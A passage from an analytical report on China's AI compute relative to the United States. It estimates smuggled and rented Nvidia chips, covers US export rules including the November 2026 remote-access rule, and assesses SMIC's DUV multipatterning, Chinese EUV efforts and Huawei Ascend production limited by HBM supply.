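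The researchers reduced these totals to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised them to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If the known cases came to 100,000 H100e, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and a million at 10%. The researchers considered detection rates across that whole range and got a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

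Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can talk to them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers by their probable annual sales, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

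Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power, excluding what it rents abroad. Nearly three quarters of the smuggled computing power arrived in 2025, after Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips came on the market and Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China.

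Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's median estimate through 2025 is 452,000 H100e. It assumes about as many chips as Epoch AI's does, but fewer of them Blackwells.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of their method. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

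The Malaysian trade figures are more independent. If the missing $3.2 billion all went to AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it bought about 180,000 H100e. Some of the money may have gone to ordinary servers, but Malaysia is only one route, so a total far below Epoch AI's range looks unlikely.

In December 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment. If the 1.5 gigawatts also include that equipment, they would power about 1.1 million H100s, or more H100e if many of the chips are Blackwells. That is well above Epoch AI's median, but it covers almost another year. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate, Epoch AI's total would have reached about the same level.

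The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute, 1.6 million H100 equivalents, would be only 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale would greatly increase China's compute but still leave it far behind America's.

### Chips that China rents

A company in Beijing can also rent processors in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. American law allowed this for years. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Exporters, however, have needed a licence since November 2023 to ship restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, a requirement that BIS confirmed in May 2026, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5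 and Macau* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not freely buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent them from a company that had bought them.

Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100 equivalents by renting, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than they had from any other source. He added up the known projects, the most important being a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then scaled up the total to allow for unknown ones. He also asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

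He doubts that this compute is useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This seems mistaken. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the data centre, while the engineers in China mostly need to send instructions and check results. A reader of the article made the same objection and pointed to a more likely obstacle, China's restrictions on exporting its users' data.

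If the objection is right, rented chips may be the most valuable part of China's supply. They include Nvidia's newest models, and Nvidia can service them, which it would not do for a large cluster of smuggled chips.

Megaspeed became the best-known supplier of rented chips. It bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware, put it in data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had found servers and racks equivalent to only 86,000. The difference is the 50,000 processors in Epoch AI's smuggling data. If those chips are in another foreign data centre serving Chinese customers, they would move from the smuggling estimate to the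 rental estimate, and China's total would hardly change.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice in November 2026. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against the company in their statement. Singapore's police have found no offence, but inquiries continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

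Investigators have spent two years on one company, and new generations of chips appear about every two years. Senior House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

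### What the November 2026 rule allows

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power overseas data centres can provide to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to keep these companies from using American chips abroad to train and run advanced models. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

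Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is about 222 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have a TPP of 54,000 each, or about three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. Harithas estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 older, slower processors. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres, each just below the threshold, to keep the million H100e that Zakaria thinks they rent.

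Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot divide a large cluster among several buildings to stay below the threshold. A Chinese company might still rent 760 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. These would be of little use for training one large model, but they could be useful for running trained models, because each site can serve different users.

BIS will consider licence applications to exceed the threshold case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show each user. ByteDance and Alibaba need a great deal of compute for these systems. Many recommenders now use the same kind of large model as chatbots, as Epoch AI notes, and run on the same chips. An operator that claims the exemption must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, but it may be difficult to check what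 a customer is running at any moment.

The new limit doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, since the rule concerns exports to overseas ones. A week before it took effect, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries as well, according to EconoTimes.

The rule has not yet had its full effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and the stated penalty is "future export restrictions". That threat is more serious for operators that want more Nvidia chips than for those content with what they have. By early December, SemiAnalysis had already tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, as EconoTimes' *China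 Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

### The gap with everything counted

The table below combines Zakaria's figures with Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to show how the competing estimates fit together. The US total is 14.4 million H100e, assuming that 72% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025 were in the United States.

| Chips added to China's total | H100e | Running total | American advantage |
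|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 12 to 1 |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.20 million | 1.36 million | 11 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 2.02 million | 7 to 1 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 5 to 1 |

The first row is about 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. Adding other Chinese chips and smuggled ones raises the share to 10%, the same as in the customs data. The customs data cover a different period, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the two Epoch AI estimates are compatible. Smuggling and renting together reduce the American advantage from about 11:1 to about 5:1. At the ends of Zakaria's 90% range, it would be 8:1 or 3:1.

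The table's estimate for China can be roughly checked against a Chinese government speech, sent to ChinaTalk by a reader, that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese AI compute statistics usually are, it equals 1.6 million H100s, somewhat below the table's 2.02 million, which excludes rented chips.

This compute is more useful for some tasks than for others. About 900,000 of China's H100e come from Chinese chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for them as unstable and badly documented. That widens the practical gap, particularly in training. But Chinese companies also bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have so much memory bandwidth that Zakaria thinks they may run finished models better than H100s do.

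The gap has probably widened since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. To keep its share, China would have to add roughly 4.5 million H100e during 2026. Huawei is expected to produce less than a million that year, and few of the H200s that Washington licensed have arrived, so smuggling and renting would have to increase several times over.

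### Did the controls cause the gap?

Rhodium Group reported that American data-centre spending was five times China's in 2022 and 2023 and ten times China's in 2025. This spending gap is at least as large as the compute gap once smuggled and rented chips are counted, so on its face it could explain the whole compute gap without any export controls. Chinese companies also have less income to invest. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

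But the controls affect both how much Chinese companies spend and how much compute they get for it. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for H20s with a combined 220,000 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. In several smuggling cases, the original price of an H100 was about $25,000. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100e, or half a million more. The loss was smaller for running models, where the H20 is strong. Buyers of smuggled chips may also have paid one and a half to two times the original price. If so, the money they spent on 660,000 H100e could have bought another 330,000 to 660,000 at the original price.

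With the same budgets and no controls, Chinese companies might have had the equivalent of about four million H100s at the end of 2025 instead of three million. The American advantage would have been about three and a half to one instead of five to one. This rough calculation ignores what Chinese companies might have saved by buying Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's.

Chinese companies would probably also have spent more. Sellers applied for licences to export 3.4 million AI chips, which together have more compute than Chinese companies had from all sources at the end of 2025. Applications are a poor guide to demand, because sellers can apply to export more chips than their customers will buy. But black-market prices and the amount of renting abroad also suggest that Chinese companies wanted more than they could legally buy. With three million more H100e, China would have had about six million,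 and the American advantage would have been less than two and a half to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

On these numbers, the United States would still have been ahead without the controls, but by perhaps half as much. Beijing's own limits on buying the H20 and H200 explain part of the remaining gap.

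The part of the gap that comes from American spending could shrink if US investors lost confidence in AI, or if Chinese companies raised enough money to match that spending. In the second case, the controls would matter much more than they have so far, because Chinese companies could afford more chips than they could legally import. They would have to smuggle or rent far more, or rely on chips made in China.

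## Can China make advanced chips without foreign machines?

China's leading foundry, SMIC, has made 7 nm-class chips since 2022 without an EUV machine, but it still prints them with older foreign machines, ASML's DUV systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), ASML machines already in the country produce every advanced chip that China makes. China's future output therefore depends on how far engineers can push those machines and how soon Chinese firms can replace them.

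SMIC could follow the example of TSMC, which began 7 nm production with DUV machines in 2018 and adopted EUV later. SMIC's N+2 process, which first appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC also had people who knew how its rivals worked. Liang Mong Song, who runs the company, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

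### How multipatterning works

In one exposure, an immersion DUV machine cannot print lines with a pitch (the distance from the middle of one line to the middle of the next) smaller than about 72 nm. The transistors in SMIC's newest process, N+3, contain silicon ridges, called fins, with a pitch of only about 32 nm.

N+3 first appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe how their team at SemiAnalysis cut one open and worked out from the spacing of the fins how SMIC had made them. The method is self-aligned quadruple patterning, which halves the pitch twice:

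1. The lithography machine prints parallel lines with a pitch of 128 nm, which is well within its limits. These lines are temporary.
2. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin, even film. An etching tool then removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
3. Another etch removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
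4. The factory etches this pattern into the layer below and repeats the coating and etching, with the new lines as the temporary ones. The pitch falls to 32 nm.
5. The lithography machine exposes the wafer again, once or several times, to mark where an etching tool should cut the lines.

A chipmaker can also print a dense layer in several exposures that each add some of the lines, but the exposures are hard to align. Suppose the lines and the gaps between them are both 16 nm wide. ASML's best immersion machines align one exposure with another to within 2.5 nm. An error of that size would leave a gap of 13.5 nm on one side of a line and 18.5 nm on the other, enough to change how the circuit behaves. The self-aligned method avoids this problem for the lines because the thickness of the film sets the spacing. But the cuts still have to land in the right places, and an uneven film moves every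 line. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that such errors get worse the further chipmakers push the technique.

Multipatterning's extra exposures are less of a problem than the extra coating, etching and inspection it requires. ASML's best immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes about 80 wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's first EUV machines with enough power for volume production. Each extra coating, etching or inspection step also takes time and can ruin a die. If multipatterning adds 100 steps and each spoils one die in a thousand, the factory loses almost 10% of its dies (1 − 0.999^100).

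SMIC also made N+3 denser by redesigning the small blocks of transistors that engineers build a chip from. The new blocks use only two fins per transistor and put electrical contacts directly on top of the transistor's gate instead of beside it. They are 228 nm tall, compared with 252 nm in N+2 and 240 nm in TSMC's N6 process. However, fewer fins carry less current. TSMC also offers faster three-fin blocks for the parts of a chip that need more speed, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin blocks in the Kirin.

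### From phone chips to AI chips

A process that is good enough for phones may be poor for AI chips, whose larger dies have a lower yield. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Suppose that 70% of its phone chips work, and that each has an area of 137 square millimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030. The yield formula, yield = e^(−D × A), then gives the number of defects per square centimetre (D), and from that the yield of an AI chip of 800 square millimetres:

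D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26

yield = e^(−0.26 × 8) ≈ 12%

A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of that size, so SMIC would get seven or eight perfect ones. The result depends heavily on the assumed yield of the phone chip:

| Yield of a 137 mm² phone chip | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Yield of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 54% |

The table includes the middle column because Huawei's newest AI chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At a phone-chip yield of 70%, smaller dies nearly triple the share of the wafer that SMIC can use. If practice raised that yield to 90%, SMIC would get more than four times as many working large dies from each wafer without any new machines.

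Low density is harder to fix. SMIC's N+3 fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC's N3P (113 million against 224 million), and the effects of low density and low yield multiply. If both companies made 800 mm² dies, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre at TSMC and 0.26 at SMIC, TSMC would get about seven times as many transistors in working dies from each wafer. If only SMIC halved its die size, the ratio would fall to about two and a half.

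N+3 also falls short in energy efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin's fastest processor core with one of Apple's low-power cores. The Apple core did 20% more work on whole-number calculations while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's design, so it is weaker evidence about SMIC than the density figures are.

SMIC keeps advancing, but it has been falling further behind TSMC. It shipped its first 7 nm chips about four years after TSMC did. Its N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which went into production in 2020, five years before the Kirin 9030. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reports that SemiAnalysis thinks the next process, N+4, could approach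 the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, also from 2020. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach Huawei's AI chips in late 2028, which would make the lag about eight years.

After that, N+5 might match the density of Intel's 18A process by moving the power wires to the back of the wafer. So SMIC has not reached the limit of DUV, but each further step is more expensive and riskier, and none would bring it level with what TSMC will be making by then.

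### Which machines China can make

Chinese firms already supply much of the equipment for the coating and etching that multipatterning adds. China's semiconductor industry association measured their share of the tools that Chinese factories bought in 2025, in figures that Tom's Hardware reports:

| Type of tool | Share from Chinese firms | Some Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC, Naura |
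| Thin-film deposition | Over 40% | Naura |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% | SiCarrier |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging | SMEE |
| All tools | 35% | |

The overall share was about 10% three years earlier. It should keep rising regardless of the tools' quality, because Beijing has required factories since the end of 2025 to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms. Naura became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025 and has started to develop lithography machines. Yet in March 2026, the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC joined a co-founder of SMIC in calling the Chinese tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

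Shares of purchases also don't measure dependence further up the supply chain. Chip factories need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for DUV machines and have barely begun research on the kind that EUV machines need. China would still be vulnerable to export controls if its own EUV machines used Japanese photoresist.

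China can still get a good deal of foreign equipment. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Some Chinese factories can still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di under Dutch licence, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that China provided about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. ASML's engineers can also keep servicing machines in advanced factories unless Congress passes the MATCH Act. Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff by hiring independent engineers and collecting spare parts on the grey market.

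In July 2026, The Information and Reuters reported that a Chinese company had started producing immersion DUV machines. Potkin identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm that had absorbed teams from China's older lithography company, SMEE, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML typically delivers about 130 immersion machines a year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

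The machine is suited to 28 nm chips and could reportedly make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng version to an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna has published nothing about speed or alignment, the two properties that matter most for multipatterning. Many critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. JP Morgan analysts noted that making a few machines is different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

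The AI Futures Project estimated in June 2026 that Chinese DUV machines would enter large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. The project had already assumed that a Chinese machine comparable to ASML's 2008 model could appear in 2027, so the July news doesn't change that estimate much. ASML took until 2015 to get from that model to the NXT:1980Di.

### How close is a Chinese EUV machine?

A team in a Shenzhen laboratory that includes former ASML engineers has built a prototype machine that produces EUV light. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) relied on two people with knowledge of the project, who said the team completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and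 Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts.

The mirrors are the main weakness, because the project cannot buy them from ZEISS. As of August 2026, no report had described the machine exposing a wafer. The government aims to have working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Other Chinese groups are working on the light source:

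- Lin Nan, who once headed light source technology at ASML, leads a team that vaporises tin with a solid-state laser, a simpler type than the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's machines. It turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, and a commercial machine would need about 5.5%.
- Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser and heats it with an electric discharge. It has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's sources.
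- Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, showed a 15-watt source in October 2026. It says 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.
- Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce the light with electrons circulating in an accelerator 100 to 150 metres around. They have reportedly received money for a test site.

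Some of these power figures compare well with the single watt of the machine that ASML delivered to Samsung in 2010. But that was a complete machine, with mirrors, moving stages and a customer to test it, while Langdao has shown only a light source. Two South Korean professors quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) think such announcements are partly political. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks Beijing may want to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine several years ago, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

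### From a prototype to volume production

ASML's history shows that a working prototype can come many years before volume production. According to Hofman, ASML began work on its first prototypes in 2001, and one of them produced test chips in 2008, two years after delivery. The first commercial product came 11 years later, in 2019. At ASML's pace, if the Chinese project met its 2028 target for working chips, it would start selling chips in about 2039.

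ASML took 13 years to get from its 2006 prototypes to a commercial product. If the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is comparable to those prototypes, the same pace would give China a commercial machine in 2038. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, which would make the interval 18 years and move the date to 2043. AI Futures Project instead estimates when China could match TSMC's first 5 nm production, which began in 2020. It gets 2037 to 2039 by matching the Shenzhen machine to ASML's prototypes of 2006 or 2008. It also makes a second estimate from the 23 years between the founding of the American EUV consortium and TSMC's 5 nm chips. A serious Chinese effort might have begun in 2015 or 2021, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044.

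Published dates look further apart than they are, because they refer to different achievements.

| Who expects it | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A light source in mass production | 2029 to 2031 |
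| Experts interviewed by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Not before the late 2030s |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production | Late 2030s or later |

China could well develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Its engineers can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin. They have former ASML staff, foreign parts to copy, and perhaps stolen designs. The government's main chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase, and lithography is among its targets. According to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*, all this should shorten the time to a first commercial system and from there to mass production. AI may also help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on, and better simulation could replace some experiments. ASML's engineers had no such tools, so forecasts based on its record may overestimate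 how long China will take.

But China also lacks much of what ASML had. Its suppliers ZEISS and TRUMPF were already among the world's best in optics and lasers before EUV, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. Export controls on other tools limit the advanced production lines where Chinese chipmakers could test a new machine. These chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy from ASML. An executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use the Chinese machines.

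Even after building its first commercial EUV machine, China would need many more to catch up. AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than 100 a year to narrow the gap in AI chips. ASML made only about 40 in 2022, three years after the first product made with EUV. Large-scale EUV production in China is therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, though a few costly chips could appear several years earlier.

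### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The timing suggests that US restrictions spurred Chinese toolmaking. Chinese toolmakers' share of domestic purchases more than tripled in the three years after October 2022, when Washington restricted tools for advanced factories. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and turned to supporting domestic toolmakers, including SiCarrier, which started in 2021, and Yuliangsheng, which started in 2022. American Affairs says Chinese toolmaking is now driven more by competition with the United States over AI and by the need to replace American suppliers.

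Bresnick points out that self-reliance was government policy long before this. SMEE began work in 2002 under a state programme to develop DUV lithography, a second programme followed in 2008, and the *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 made EUV a national goal. The sources who told Reuters about the EUV project, who know it from the inside, also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips.

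However, the long record of state programmes doesn't fully support that side. Two decades of policy gave SMEE money but few customers, and Chinese toolmakers' sales took off only when the controls gave factories a reason to buy from them. Other dates fit both accounts. China began aggressively recruiting foreign chip experts in 2019, the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List and SMIC lost its chance of an EUV machine.

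The two sides are also partly measuring different things. When a factory replaces a good American etching tool with a worse Chinese one, the Chinese toolmaker gains revenue and experience, but the factory makes fewer working chips. The controls can therefore speed up Chinese toolmaking while slowing Chinese chipmaking, possibly for many years.

Purchase records for individual factories would help settle whether American controls or Beijing's policy caused the switch to Chinese equipment, because the controls mainly restricted advanced factories. If the controls caused it, the Chinese share of purchases should have risen earlier and further at those factories. If Beijing's policy caused it, the share should have risen at restricted and unrestricted factories alike, starting before October 2022. Records from 2026 onward will be less useful, because the rule that half of new equipment must be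 Chinese now affects every factory.

The differences between types of tool are weak evidence that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers grow. Chinese firms have gained most in etching and deposition, where the American rules cut off important suppliers, and least in lithography, where ASML could keep selling many DUV machines. But lithography machines are also the hardest to make, which may explain the smaller gains. It would be more useful to know whether growth in each category accelerated after the rules changed, and whether the Chinese tools match foreign ones in speed and yield.

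The MATCH Act would extend the experiment to lithography. SMIC and CXMT would have to rely more on Aishengna's machines, which could give Aishengna the production experience that Chinese lithography firms have always lacked. But the two chipmakers would lose ASML's servicing immediately, and Aishengna plans to have built only about 25 machines by the end of 2027, so the law would reduce China's chip production well before it produced a competitor to ASML. That could suit a strategy of holding China back until the early 2030s, but it would be risky for one that needs China to depend on foreign machines indefinitely.

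## Can Huawei and its suppliers produce enough AI chips?

SMIC can print processor dies on the ASML machines it already owns, but Huawei, China's leading chip designer, also needs memory and packaging to turn them into finished AI chips. It needs a lot of both because each of its Ascend chips is much slower than one of Nvidia's. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a model whose median estimate is that Huawei can make 1.5 million Ascends that year, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is far larger, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

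### How Epoch AI's model works

Memory is the part Huawei has the most trouble getting, so Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory could supply. The kind of memory also determines which chip Huawei can build. Its newest processor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same arithmetic speed. The 950DT has HBM, which delivers 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has a cheaper kind, probably similar to the LPDDR memory in phones, which delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei also still makes the older 910C, which can use the HBM it stockpiled from Samsung.

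| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total. It also shows that the 950 is slower than the chip it replaces, which the Council on Foreign Relations takes as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to produce advanced chips in China. The 950's smaller dies are consistent with this, since smaller dies suit SMIC's low yield.

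Huawei's disadvantages in numbers and in speed multiply:

Units: 5.9 million / 1.5 million ≈ 3.9

Compute per chip: 3.9 H100e / 0.59 H100e ≈ 6.6

Total: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations got a similar result in December 2025 without modelling memory. It assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. Huawei's output still came to only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

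### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Most of Huawei's past production depended on parts from abroad. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips needed about two million dies, not counting any lost in packaging. TSMC could therefore have made the dies for nearly all of them, so Huawei's shipments through 2025 are weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

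Chinese companies also collected 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including seven million in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so those seven million were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026:

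Huawei's share: 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80% ≈ 166 million GB

Already used: 122 million GB, in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs

Remaining: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 910Cs

The last two lines allow for packaging errors that ruin a fifth of the memory. HBM smuggled in 2025 could be enough for another 150,000 910Cs, but this figure is much less certain. Epoch AI derived it from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Analysts suspect both distributors of selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

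### Why memory is the limit

SMIC appears to have capacity to spare. The 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 2.1 million working dies of 400 square millimetres each. Roughly 140 fit on a wafer. If the yield on phone chips is 70%, about 35% of these dies would work, or 49 per wafer. SMIC would then have to process some 44,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. That is about 6% of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC can process for 7 nm and better chips in 2026.

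Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make the dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough memory for them. They expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks of HBM that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. China's requests in trade talks support their view that memory is the limit, since Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

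CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that the company will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But CXMT would reach each level only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Allowing for both delays cuts the estimate of Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2026 by three-quarters.

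A lack of money is unlikely to hold CXMT back. It had a record year in 2026, and its shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading. But most of this success comes from ordinary DRAM, and each wafer CXMT switches to HBM leaves it with less DRAM to sell during a shortage. HBM takes less than a tenth of its wafers in 2026.

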